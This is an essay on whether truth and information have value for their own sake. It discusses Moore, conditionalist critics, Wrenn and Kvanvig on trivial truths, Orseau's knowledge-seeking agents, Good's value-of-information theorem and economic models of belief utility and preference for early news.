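One argument against *intrinsicalism*, Moore's view, is that it is too indiscriminate and so has trouble locating final value. For example, a crossword solver might value an answer only if she works it out herself. If Moore places the value in a whole made up of the answer and the work, he seems to misplace it, because the answer is what she is pleased to have.

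Olson also argued that intrinsicalism leads to symptoms of what he called "evaluative schizophrenia". When the solver looks up the last answer, Moore might say that the answer keeps its value but that getting it this way adds something equally bad. The solver ought then to be equally pleased and displeased, but in fact she doesn't care. Moore can avoid this by denying that the answer ever had value by itself, but that brings back the problem of location.

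Olson also argues that conditionalism is the more economical theory. This doesn't seem to help with mind-damaging truths, because each side needs three numbers to value the four outcomes once we set one of them to zero.

Miles Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* argues that the conditionalists' favourite examples fail by their own standards. If a thing has final value, Tucker says, it can't have that value because something else is valuable. But Kagan said that the pen has final value because it was useful, and a thing is useful only because what it brings about is valuable, so the pen is valuable because something else is. The same reasoning applies to the coat, which people would not value if keeping warm weren't valuable, and to the dress, which would have a different value if Diana had been a villain.

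Tucker considered two other accounts of final value. On one, a thing has final value only if we should care about it for its own sake. On the other, it has final value only if it contributes directly to the value of the world. He argued that the pen, the dress and the coat fail both tests, since we care about them, and they contribute to the world's value, because of something else. A conditionalist might answer that a thing can have final value as long as its value doesn't depend *only* on the value of other things. Tucker objected that ordinary tools would then have final value too, since the value of a knife depends partly on its shape. He concluded that the three objects have sentimental value, which is neither value as a means nor value as an end.

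This is a strong reply to the examples, but it doesn't obviously touch the exception for mind-damaging truths. It would do so if a truth were valuable in a sound mind because a sound mind is valuable. But consider an agent with the utility function

$$U = 3I(1-D)$$

where *I* and *D* stand for the truth and the damage, as before. This agent is indifferent to damage when there is no truth to be had. It can't be valuing the truth because of the separate value of an intact mind, since it gives an intact mind no separate value. The damage is just a circumstance in which the truth is worth nothing. (Tucker conceded that some other examples, such as the untouched forest, may escape his argument.)

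Tucker raised a more serious challenge to conditional values in *From an Axiological Standpoint*. Whenever something seems to be valuable only on a condition, he argued, we can find a wider state of affairs that includes the condition and is valuable unconditionally. Suppose that Linus and Sally's friendship is good only if it makes them happy. We could say that the friendship has conditional value, or that their *happy friendship* has unconditional value. Tucker preferred the second description because the happy friendship already includes everything that explains the value. By the same reasoning, anyone who seems to value truth except when it damages the mind really values knowing the truth with a sound mind, and values that unconditionally.

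Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already discussed this sort of move and thought it got the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also pointed out that we respond to valuable things in many ways, such as by cherishing or protecting them, and that these attitudes are directed at things, not states of affairs. Both points are plausible for dresses and forests, but they help less with truth, because a person's knowing something is already a state of affairs, and nobody cherishes a woman's knowledge of the age of the universe the way they might cherish a dress.

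### Whether the descriptions ever disagree about what to do

Here is how each side can account for the cancelling agent's utilities. Damage lowers utility by 10 in every case.

| Description | Truth in a sound mind | Truth in a damaged mind |
|---|---|---|
| Moore: the truth always has value | 3 | 3 − 10 − 3 for the combination = −10 |
| Moore or Tucker: only the whole has value | 0 + 3 for the whole = 3 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
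| Conditionalist: damage removes the value | 3 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

The totals are the same, so the agent makes the same choices whichever description is true of it. This also holds for the reversing agent, which gives truth with damage a utility of −12. A conditionalist can say that the truth is worth −2 in a damaged mind. Jonathan Dancy, for example, thinks a thing's intrinsic value can change from good to bad with its context. Moore would say that the truth is still worth 3 but that combining it with damage subtracts 5. Once the utility of every outcome is fixed, the two sides agree about every choice.

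The two descriptions can still give different answers if somebody uses one as a rule for cases she hasn't considered yet. Suppose a follower of Moore writes down that combining truth with damage always has a value of −3. Then she meets a truth worth 20. Her rule gives it a utility of 20 − 10 − 3 = 7 even if it damages her, so she listens. The conditionalist's rule gives −10, so he refuses. The follower of Moore could have avoided this by making the badness of the combination grow with the value of the truth, but the term "organic unity" doesn't imply that it should.

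Rewording one description as the other can also change the value by accident. "Information is good unless it damages a mind" gives value to an unread book, since an unread book damages nobody, while "It is good for a sound mind to know the truth" gives the book no value until somebody reads it.

The worst mistake is to use both descriptions at once. If a woman assigns 3 to the truth because her mind is sound, and another 3 to the whole state of knowing it with a sound mind, she counts the same value twice. Tucker warned against this kind of double counting. It can change her decision. With a 30% chance of damage, listening has an expected utility of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.9, so she should refuse. Double counting raises it to 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2, so she listens.

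The philosophers therefore disagree about where the value lies and how people ought to feel about it, but an agent can choose well without settling either question. Moore's theory makes the sceptic's position sound better because she can say that truth keeps its value in every case, but she still needs the exception.

### Truths not worth knowing

Some people make an exception for truths that do neither harm nor good. Chase Wrenn's *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, a reply to Jonathan Kvanvig's *Pointless Truth* (2008), gives the example of whether the number of blades of grass in a certain yard is prime. Nobody seems to be missing anything by not knowing this, but if truth is good for its own sake in every case, even this should be good to know.

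Wrenn began by rejecting an easy argument that truth isn't intrinsically good because people are sometimes better off without it. A dying man may have happier last days if he doesn't know that they are his last. In an example from Stephen Stich, a traveller whose plane is going to crash is better off with a false belief about when it leaves. These cases show only that truth doesn't have *overriding* value, which would outweigh everything else. Truth could have intrinsic value in both cases and still be outweighed by the value of a peaceful death or a long life.

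Philosophers often express this by saying that truth is "prima facie" good, or good "other things being equal". Wrenn disliked both phrases. A chair is prima facie sturdy if it looks sturdy, but it may still collapse when someone sits on it. Likewise, something prima facie good might turn out not to be good at all, which isn't what the defenders of truth mean.

Wrenn objects to the phrase "other things being equal" because the other things can't all be equal. If we compare believing a truth with believing its denial, and keep the person's evidence equally good in both cases, we have to change something else, such as her other beliefs or how she came by them. Wrenn thought that anyone who uses the phrase must therefore say which things they mean. A utility function does this to some extent. When the outweighing agent gives a truth the value 3, it compares outcomes that involve the same damage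 but differ in whether it learns the truth.

To find out how good truth is by itself, Wrenn looked for truths with no other value. Kvanvig had called such truths *pointless*, but Wrenn noticed that Kvanvig used the word in three senses. Let *v* be the value of believing a certain truth, apart from its being true, and let *t* be the value its truth adds.

- In one sense, a truth is pointless if believing it has no value overall, so that *v* + *t* = 0. Its truth may be worth something, but there is an equal disadvantage.
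- In another sense, it is pointless if believing it has no value apart from its truth, so that *v* = 0. This leaves it open what *t* is.
- Sometimes Kvanvig meant that the lack of any other value undermines the value of truth, so that *t* = 0 because *v* = 0.

If an equal disadvantage offsets the value of a truth, that is outweighing, or more exactly a tie. If the truth's lack of other value undermines the value of its being true, that is cancelling, and it makes a real exception. Wrenn used the word only for truths with no value apart from their truth, which is sensible because it leaves open whether they are worth knowing.

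Kvanvig thought that even trivial truths, such as the number of blades of grass, are good to know for their own sake. On his view, we don't count the blades because we have limited time and more urgent things to do. He asked what an ideal knower would be like in a world with no unmet needs and no limits on thought. Centuries of theology suggest that such a being would know everything, including how many blades of grass there are. Michael Lynch argued similarly that if we could have true beliefs without giving anything up, it would be good to believe all and only what is true.

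Wrenn made the argument sharper by comparing two beings. One knows everything, while the other knows every truth that matters and none of the pointless ones. The being that knows everything does seem better in some way. Kvanvig had doubted that the other being could exist, since to know which truths are pointless it would have to know the pointless truths themselves. Wrenn answered that it need only know which *questions* are pointless. It can know that nothing hangs on whether the number of blades is prime without knowing whether it is. (Whether people like us can sort truths before learning them is another matter.)

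Wrenn also pointed out that the appeal to theology is weaker than it looks. People think of God as all-knowing because they already think that knowing everything is part of being perfect, so God's knowledge can't be what makes knowing everything ideal. Still, another consideration supports Kvanvig's view. People spend years finding out how the universe began or doing metaphysics, often with no prospect of any use, and this is harder to justify if truth has no value for its own sake.

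### How little truth might be worth

Even if Kvanvig and Lynch are right that we should want pointless truths when they require no sacrifice, we learn very little from this about how much to want them. Someone who values a truth at 3 and someone who values it at a billionth will both accept it if they have to give up nothing for it. Wrenn therefore asked how much people *ought* to give up for a truth.

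Wrenn thought that refusing a pointless truth is never a mistake, however small the sacrifice needed to learn it. Suppose someone could know everything by enduring a one-second headache, but prefers to know only what matters and keep her head clear. Wrenn couldn't see that she is making a mistake. Someone else might happily put up with three minutes of discomfort for one pointless truth, and he isn't making a mistake either. By contrast, a man who won't give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* cares too little about beauty. Wrenn therefore concluded that truth is either the least of the intrinsic goods or not one at all.

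We can easily judge that some truths are worth less than some beautiful things, though a defender of truth might say that its value is of a different kind and can't be compared with that of pleasure or beauty. If a genie offered to tell you the number of blades of grass in exchange for removing every trace of the *Mona Lisa* from the universe, it would obviously be wrong to accept.

Truth also doesn't always outweigh other goods of the mind, such as having good reasons for one's beliefs. Wrenn imagined two oracles who make pointless pronouncements. One is right 60% of the time but gives no reasons and sounds implausible. The other is right 59.9% of the time and gives arguments that make her pronouncements convincing. After consulting one of them, you will forget the oracle and keep only the belief. Wrenn thought someone who chooses the slightly less reliable oracle isn't making a mistake,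 so the extra chance of truth can't always matter more than the reasons.

He then argued that truth has no intrinsic value. If one pointless truth were worth a little, a billion should be worth a lot. Yet he thought nobody would be wrong to refuse a billion of them to avoid a ten-minute headache. The simplest explanation is that each one is worth nothing.

This argument has a gap because, on Moore's principle, a billion truths need not be worth a billion times as much as one. Their total value might approach a ceiling, as it approaches 9 in the earlier formula 9*n*/(*n* + 2). Wrenn noticed this possibility in a note and set it aside, on the grounds that the intrinsic goodness of one true belief shouldn't depend on how many others a person has. Moore could agree that it doesn't and still deny that the value of the whole collection is the sum of the values of the beliefs. A conditionalist wouldn't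 need to agree, since the number of other beliefs is another circumstance on which a belief's intrinsic value could depend.

The ceiling helps only a little, however. If the ceiling is 9 and the badness of a short headache is 1, a large enough collection of truths is still worth a headache, and refusing it would be a mistake. The ceiling could explain why refusing is never a mistake only if it were lower than the badness of even the slightest discomfort. Wrenn's claim that truth's value is minimal is therefore easier to defend than his claim that it is nil.

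The philosopher Justin Fisher suggested to Wrenn a case that tests whether a pointless truth has even minimal value, without requiring you to give anything up for it. You can have either a 99% or a 100% chance of getting the truth. You should prefer the certainty if the truth has any value, and you have no reason to care if it has none. Many people will probably feel that certainty is better, though it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the value of the truth or to a habit of preferring more of whatever is on offer.

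Wrenn offered several explanations of such feelings that don't require truth to have intrinsic value. Caring about truth for its own sake may be good for us, since curiosity leads to useful discoveries and many people enjoy it. True beliefs also tend to come with success, and psychologists have found that people come to like a neutral thing when it regularly appears alongside something they like. Finally, belief may have truth as its built-in goal, as chess has checkmate, which players have to treat as intrinsically good even though it isn't. One of the 2010 commenters had similarly suggested that people might treat information as a terminal value only because it helps with almost everything.

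None of this makes it incoherent to value truth for its own sake. Wrenn said explicitly that it may be perfectly appropriate to care about truth this way, and that people may care to different degrees. The brother who wants his sister to live has a reason that almost everyone shares, while the grass-counter may have only a personal taste. Expected utility theory does not distinguish between them. But if Wrenn is right, anyone who tells other people they must gather and preserve information for its own sake, as CannibalSmith did, needs a better argument than the appeal of knowing everything.

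### Information as such and the charge of circularity

CannibalSmith's claim was about information, not just true belief, which makes it harder to defend. Luciano Floridi, who argued that semantic information must be true, has also argued that everything that exists has some intrinsic value as an information object and deserves at least minimal moral respect. Kenneth Einar Himma objected in *There's Something about Mary* (2004) that Floridi's arguments don't establish this and that the view is implausible by ordinary intuition.

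Himma seems to be right about ordinary intuition. When a library burns down, people mourn the books, but nobody mourns the arrangement of the ashes when the wind later scatters them, even though that arrangement might take more bits to describe than all the books did. If information as such had value, losing the arrangement would be at least as bad as losing the books. People usually want information to be about something they care to know.

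The obvious repair is to exempt trivial information, but according to the 2010 objection, this would leave only a circular claim. The objection defeats the repair if "trivial" means "not worth having", because the claim would then be that all information is valuable except the information that isn't, which is equally true of furniture or anything else.

The exemption isn't circular if "trivial" means "having no value apart from being true". The claim is then that truth adds value to a belief whenever the belief is also good for something else. This could be false, so it isn't empty, but it is strange. Suppose truth adds 3 to the value of any belief that has some other use, and nothing to a belief that has none. The truth about the grass is then worth nothing. If somebody offers a penny for the right answer, and a penny is worth 0.001, the truth becomes worth 3.001, and nearly all of the increase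 is supposed to be value for its own sake. It is hard to see how a penny could add so much value of that kind.

We could smooth this out by making the bonus for truth grow with the belief's other value, so that a truth with little other value gets only a small bonus. But then the bonus just adds extra weight to the belief's usefulness, and truth is hardly being valued for its own sake.

A better way is to look at what the truth is about. Wrenn observed, following Kvanvig, that measuring how fast the universe is expanding adds far more to a person's picture of the world than deducing "*p* or *q*" from a *p* that she already believes. If she values the completeness of that picture, she will care much more about the expansion than about the deduction, and a measure of how much each truth adds can explain why without an exception. This is easier to see in an agent whose utility function contains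 only such a measure.

### An agent that values only information

Laurent Orseau described a *knowledge-seeking agent* in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). The agent starts by assigning probabilities to many hypotheses about how its environment responds to its actions, then updates them as it acts and observes. Its only goal is to learn about its environment, so its utility function has to measure how much it learns.

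Surprise is a natural measure of information, because the more improbable an observation was, the more the agent seems to learn from it. If the agent gave an observation the probability *p*, its surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*. An observation that was certain to happen carries 0 bits, and one that had a probability of one half carries 1 bit.

This works well as long as nothing in the environment is random. Suppose a sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one, and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red. When the agent opens the box, its surprise is about 0.15 bits if the ball is red and about 3.32 bits if it is blue. Its expected surprise is therefore 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. If it opens the box again, it gets 0 bits, because it already knows the colour.

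A coin that the agent knows to be fair lies next to the box. Each toss gives the agent 1 bit of surprise, which is more than it expects from the box. It will therefore keep tossing the coin forever and never open the box, although it has nothing to learn from the coin. A detuned television would give it even more surprise, since the screen shows thousands of unpredictable dots at once. The 2010 commenter who asked about a random number generator left running for a year had found the same problem.

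It is tempting to fix this with an exception, so that surprise is valuable unless it comes from a random source. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter did something better in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), where "stochastic" means partly random. They changed what the agent counts as information. Instead of asking how improbable an observation was, their agent asks how far the observation changes the probabilities of its hypotheses. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation *e* and *P*(*h* | *e*) is its probability afterwards, the information gained is

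$$\sum_h P(h \mid e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}$$

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new probabilities and the old ones. When the coin lands heads, the probabilities of the agent's hypotheses about the world don't change. Every fraction in the sum is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the agent gains nothing. The agent still expects to gain 0.47 bits from opening the box, so it opens the box and leaves the coin alone.

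An exception for random sources would have done worse than the new measure, because many sources are only partly random. Suppose a new box is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball, and a friend who is right 90% of the time tells the agent which color it is. The friend's report carries 1 bit of surprise. The exception would have to count all of that bit or none of it. Under the new measure, the agent gains about 0.53 bits of information about the ball's color, and the other 0.47 are noise from the friend's mistakes. If the friend were right only half the time, the gain would be 0.

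Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes. They also showed that it avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. Its utility function needs no exception for traps, because an agent that values only information has a reason to avoid getting stuck where there is nothing more to learn. It would turn down most mind-damaging truths for the same reason, as long as it understood how the damage would affect its later learning.

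Under the new measure, the agent places no value on knowing some truths, such as that the coin landed heads at noon, which Kvanvig's ideal knower would certainly want to know. A sceptic might therefore object that the measure is only an exception in disguise. But an exception takes away, in some circumstance, a value that a thing has elsewhere, and this agent never valued the results of coin tosses except as evidence about how its environment works. It values that evidence at the same rate wherever it finds it.

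## What changes when knowledge itself counts as an outcome

An agent that values only information has a reason to learn almost everything. An agent that maximises expected utility and doesn't value information for its own sake still never has a reason to avoid *cost-free information*, meaning information that leaves the agent's utility and available choices unchanged if the agent learns it and then ignores it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. So when somebody gives something up to avoid learning a truth, either one of the theorem's assumptions fails or she cares about what she knows apart from any use she could make of it.

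### Good's theorem

Suppose a woman finds a mushroom and thinks there is an 80% chance it is edible. Eating it is worth 5 to her if it is edible and −30 if it is poisonous, and leaving it is worth 0. If she has to decide now, eating it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so she leaves it. But if she can look it up in a reliable field guide first, she will eat it only if it is edible, and her expected utility rises to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4. The guide is worth 4 to her even if she cares about mushrooms only as food.

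The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof that covers every case of this kind. Let *U*(*A*, *s*) be the utility of action *A* when the world is in state *s*, and let *e* be a possible result of looking. The part of an action's expected utility that comes from the cases with result *e* is

$$g(e, A) = \sum_s P(e, s)\,U(A, s)$$

An agent that decides now has to choose one action for all results. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each result. Whatever action the first agent chooses, the second does at least as well on every result, because it could always choose the same action. Adding up the results gives

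$$\sum_e \max_A g(e, A) \;\ge\; \max_A \sum_e g(e, A)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of deciding now. For the mushroom, eating contributes 4 from the edible cases and −6 from the poisonous ones, while leaving it contributes 0 from each. Looking first allows eating it only if it is edible, which gives 4 + 0 = 4. Deciding now gives at most 0, from leaving it, because eating it gives 4 − 6 = −2.

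The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the agent finds. Suppose that instead of a guide, the woman has a friend whose opinion would move her from 80% to either 85% or 70%. Even at 85%, eating has an expected utility of −0.25, so she would leave the mushroom in both cases. The friend's opinion is worth nothing to her, but it does no harm because she can ignore it.

The theorem is about what the agent expects before it looks, so the misleading red ball from the 2010 thread is compatible with it.

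Good wasn't the first to have the idea. He cited a partial anticipation by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer from 1961, and Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954. Skyrms also found it in two manuscript pages that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ramsey drew a graph of how well an agent can expect to do at each probability *p*. For the mushroom, this is

$$V(p) = \max(0,\; 35p - 30)$$

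The graph is flat until *p* reaches 6/7, where eating becomes worthwhile, and then climbs to 5. Each action gives a straight line, and since the agent always picks the action with the highest line, the graph can bend upwards but never downwards. A function with this shape is *convex*, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. At *p* = 0.8, the line from *V*(0) = 0 to *V*(1) = 5 has a height of 4 while the graph is still at 0, and this gap is the value of the guide.

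### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem concerns only the instrumental value of information, because the utility *U*(*A*, *s*) depends on what the agent does and how the world is, not on what the agent knows. Lazrak (2004), in *Generalized Stochastic Differential Utility and Preference for Information*, distinguishes the extrinsic, or instrumental, motive for wanting information, which is to make better plans, from the intrinsic motive, which comes from liking or disliking having it. He points out that in the standard economic model, an agent whose consumption is already fixed doesn't care how much it learns about that consumption.

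The proof also assumes that looking doesn't alter the state of the world or the available actions. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Other people's reactions can also violate this assumption. Knowing about her mission puts the spy from the 2010 thread in danger, even if she never acts on what she knows.

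The agent must also be sure that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent that is unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence.

Good's theorem also makes a less obvious assumption about how the agent evaluates its actions. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by how well it can expect things to go given that it performs the action, even if the action is only a sign of a good outcome and not a cause of it. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails for such agents. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. An experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If her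 predictions are right 90% of the time, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, since it expects $900,000 that way and $101,000 if it takes both.

Now the experimenter offers the agent a look inside the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. After looking, the agent will take both boxes, because that adds $1,000 whatever it saw. But taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so the agent expects only $101,000 if it looks. It would pay almost $799,000 not to look. An agent that judges actions by what they cause would take both boxes with or without looking, so it would have no reason to refuse the offer.

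Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem also covers learning that makes claims more or less probable without making the agent certain of any of them. The agent need only trust its later beliefs, meaning that if it supposes it will come to give a claim a probability of 0.7, it gives the claim 0.7 on that supposition now. Its current probability for a claim therefore equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one, so an agent that expects to become more confident on average should already be more confident.

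### The taxi driver and the mystery play

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008) examined cases where utility depends on the agent's knowledge as well as on the state of the world and the agent's decision. In one case, a taxi driver is taking a passenger to a mystery play and will reveal the ending unless she tips him. Suppose the play is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 4 spoiled, and the tip costs 3. She gets 10 − 3 = 7 if she tips and 4 if she doesn't, so she should tip. She would be right to pay up to 6 to avoid learning how the play ends.

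This doesn't refute Good's theorem, because the ending isn't cost-free information. If the passenger hears the ending, ignores it and goes to the play as planned, she gets 4 instead of 10. In the proof, the agent that looks first can always do as well as the agent that doesn't by choosing the same action. The passenger can't, because the play is worth less to her once she knows how it ends.

The theorem still applies to what she does with the knowledge after she has it. Suppose she could have dinner instead, which is worth 5. If she hears the ending, she will skip the play and go to dinner, so hearing it leaves her 10 − 5 = 5 worse off. This net loss combines a loss of 6 from having the knowledge, which lowers the value of the evening she had planned, with a gain of 1 from using it to change her plans. Good proved that the value of using knowledge is never negative, but the value of merely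 having it can be positive, zero or negative. Anyone who values information for its own sake is talking about the value of having it.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the passenger dislikes knowing how mysteries end. If the theatre had cancelled the play for good, she might happily hear the ending out of curiosity. Say that this is worth 1 to her. Knowing the ending is then worth 1 if she isn't going to see the play and −6 if she is, which is an exception of the reversed kind. (As with the film ending, someone could say instead that the lost surprise outweighs the knowledge.)

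### Utility that depends on belief

The passenger either knows the ending or doesn't, but people also care about how probable they think something is. Economists represent this with a *belief utility*, a function φ(*p*) that measures how good it is for the agent to assign probability *p* to something, apart from any use of the belief.

Take an applicant who has a sealed letter telling her whether she has got a job. The job wouldn't start for months, and there is nothing she could do differently in the meantime. If she leaves the letter sealed, her belief utility is φ(*p*), where *p* is her probability that she got the job. If she opens it, she will be certain that she got the job with probability *p* and certain that she didn't with probability 1 − *p*. The value of opening it is therefore

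$$p\,\varphi(1) + (1-p)\,\varphi(0) - \varphi(p)$$

The value of the job makes no difference to her choice. If having it is worth 20, she expects 20*p* from it whether or not she opens the letter today.

Suppose that her belief utility takes these values:

| Probability that she got the job | Belief utility φ | Average if she opens the letter | Value of opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
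| 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 3/4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the probability of good news is 1/4, she leaves the letter sealed. She values a small hope more than a quarter of the pleasure of certainty, and opening the letter would probably destroy that hope. When the probability is 3/4, she opens it, because the remaining doubt bothers her more than its size would suggest. She has the same values and maximises expected utility in both cases, as long as her beliefs count as part of the outcome. This function exactly describes her exception if she states it as "I want to know, unless it's probably bad news".

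Her belief utility isn't convex, since at 1/4 the straight line from φ(0) to φ(1) passes below the graph. This is no accident. Information is never unwelcome to an agent, whatever it believes at the start, if and only if φ is convex. To see why, suppose that a hint will move the agent's probability from *p* either down to *q*₁ or up to *q*₂. As the average has to equal *p*, the chance of moving up must be

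$$w = \frac{p - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}$$

The hint gives the agent an expected belief utility of (1 − *w*)φ(*q*₁) + *w*φ(*q*₂), which is the height at *p* of the straight line joining the two points. If φ is convex, that line never passes below the graph, so the agent doesn't expect to lose belief utility. The same holds for hints with more than two possible results. If φ isn't convex, some such line passes below the graph at some point, and the agent would refuse a hint that moved its belief from that point to one end of the line or the other.

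Someone may welcome the whole truth and still refuse part of it. Suppose that another applicant's belief utility is 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 at probabilities 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. At 1/2 he opens the letter, since that gives him an average of 0.5 instead of 0.4. But if a colleague offers a rumour that would move his probability to 1/4 or 3/4, he doesn't want to hear it, because the average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 he has now.

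Asking only for good news is also harder than it seems. Suppose the first applicant, at 1/4, tells a friend to open the letter and speak only if she got the job. If he says nothing, she will know she didn't get it, so the instruction is as bad as opening the letter herself. It is slightly less bad if the friend may not have read the letter. If there is an even chance that he has read it, she hears good news with probability 1/8, and otherwise his silence lowers her probability from 1/4 to 1/7. If φ is linear between 0 and 1/4, her expected belief utility is about 0.325, still less than the 0.4 she gets by asking him nothing.

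Belief utility can also describe the three meanings of "except". If an agent is undecided on a question at *p* = 1/2, staying undecided has utility 0, and the agent values the truth at 3 whatever the answer is, then φ is 3 at both ends and 0 in the middle, which is a convex shape. The outweighing agent keeps this function when its mind is damaged. The cancelling agent's function becomes flat at 0, which is still weakly convex and makes the agent indifferent to the answer. The reversing agent's function falls to −2 at both ends and stays at 0 in the middle, so it is no longer convex. So only an exception that makes information unwelcome in itself requires a belief utility that isn't convex everywhere.

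### Refusing information that would help

An aversion to a belief can be strong enough to outweigh the practical value of learning the truth. Chen's *Information Greenhouse* (2026) studies a patient who may refuse a medical test even though only people who have taken it can get treatment. Chen builds on a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy in which people care about the hope or dread they feel while they wait. The patient's later prospects have some value *v*, and how he feels about them now is φ(*v*). He avoids information if φ is concave (bends downwards everywhere), seeks it if φ is convex and is neutral if φ is a straight line.

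To put numbers to Chen's model, suppose that φ(*v*) is the square root of *v* and that the patient thinks he has an even chance of being sick. If he isn't sick, his prospects are worth 1. If he is sick, they are worth 0.16 without treatment and 0.25 with it, after allowing for the unpleasantness of the treatment. The test improves his expected prospects from 0.58 to 0.625, and a patient who cared only about his health and the treatment would take it. But his feelings about the two options are

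$$\text{Test:}\quad 0.5\sqrt{1} + 0.5\sqrt{0.25} = 0.75$$

$$\text{No test:}\quad \sqrt{0.58} \approx 0.762$$

He refuses. The test is useful to him, but not useful enough to make up for the hope it might take away. If treatment were good enough to raise his prospects to 0.36, testing would give him 0.8 and he would accept.

Chen also finds that more information can sometimes make the test acceptable. A doctor may persuade a frightened patient to take it by promising in advance that, if the result is bad, she will then tell him about his outlook in a way that tends to comfort him. The patient is averse to ending up with certain beliefs, rather than to doctors or tests as such, so his choice also depends on what he might hear after the result.

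### Early and late news

Economists came to the same mathematics by asking when people want uncertainty to end. Suppose someone has a chance *p* of winning a prize next year. She can hear the result today or next year, and she can't use the news to plan anything. An ordinary expected-utility model in which outcomes are prizes treats the two cases as the same gamble. David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) developed a theory in which the two can differ. As Lazrak explains, it allows an agent to like or dislike information for its own sake.

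This connects to belief utility if φ measures how the winner-to-be feels while she waits. Hearing today then gives her *p*φ(1) + (1 − *p*)φ(0), and hearing next year gives her φ(*p*). She wants early news when the first is larger, which is the same comparison the applicant made with her letter. She prefers early news if φ is convex and late news if it is concave, whatever the odds.

Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak (1998) studied the question using two-stage lotteries, in which the first stage determines what the agent will believe and the second determines what happens, given those beliefs. Stanca (2023) notes in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that this let them connect a taste for information that has no use with the statistician David Blackwell's ranking of information sources. In Blackwell's ranking, one source is more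 informative than another if every expected-utility maximiser would do at least as well with it, whatever their decision and prior beliefs. A more informative source spreads the agent's possible beliefs further apart without changing their average. An agent with a convex φ likes this spread, so it agrees with Blackwell's ranking even when it has no decision to make.

We can't always infer such tastes from choices between gambles. Stanca compares a single coin toss that fixes how much a person consumes in every later period with a series of tosses, one for each period. With the single toss, she learns everything at the start, which she may like, but all her later consumption depends on one result. If she picks the series, she may still like early news but care more about spreading her risks. Lazrak found a similar difficulty in the models. In the broad class he studied, an agent's attitude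 to risk largely determines its attitude to information, so a model that an economist chose to describe caution about money may also imply an unintended love or fear of news.

### When a love of truth looks like a use for it

Ramsey's graph of how well an agent can expect to do is convex, and so is the belief utility of an agent that never minds learning. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, describe it as well known that, conversely, every convex function of beliefs is the best expected utility available in some decision problem. So if an agent's belief utility is convex, we can invent a practical problem in which an agent with no curiosity would value every piece of information exactly as much as the first agent does.

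Suppose that an agent likes certainty about some question and has the belief utility φ(*p*) = *p*². Now imagine a second agent that doesn't care about the question but has to make a bet on it. It chooses a number *r* between 0 and 1, wins 2*r* − *r*² if the answer is yes and loses *r*² if the answer is no. Its expected winnings are

$$p(2r - r^2) - (1-p)r^2 = 2pr - r^2$$

This is largest when *r* = *p*, and the winnings are then *p*², the same as the first agent's belief utility. At *p* = 1/2, the truth is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to the first agent. The bettor expects 1/4 if it bets now. If it hears the answer first, it chooses *r* = 1 or *r* = 0 and expects 1/2, so the truth is also worth 1/4 to the bettor. Any hint is worth the same to both agents, whatever the probability. The same construction works for every convex φ because at each point φ equals the highest of its tangent lines, and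 each tangent line can serve as one of the bets.

A forecaster who cares only about money can value information just as much as the knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed. Frankel and Kamenica show that the agent's measure of information, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also the value of information to a forecaster whose pay is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true outcome. Before opening the box that probably holds a red ball, she does best to report 0.9 for red, and her expected pay is about −0.47. After opening it, she reports 1 for the right colour and gets 0. Opening the box is therefore worth about 0.47 to her, as it is to the knowledge-seeking agent.

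In *Cardinal Representations of Information*, Mensch (2018) reaches a similar result without starting from a utility over beliefs. If an agent's preferences between sources of information satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a few other conditions, including that more information in Blackwell's sense is better, then for any starting beliefs, the agent ranks the sources as if by their expected utility in some decision problem.

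This gives new support to the 2010 commenter who suspected that people mistake information's usefulness for a terminal value. If someone welcomes every truth, we may be unable to tell from her choices about what to learn whether she values truth for itself or has a use for it. It doesn't follow that she must really value it as a means, because the matching problem is hypothetical and she may not face any such bet.

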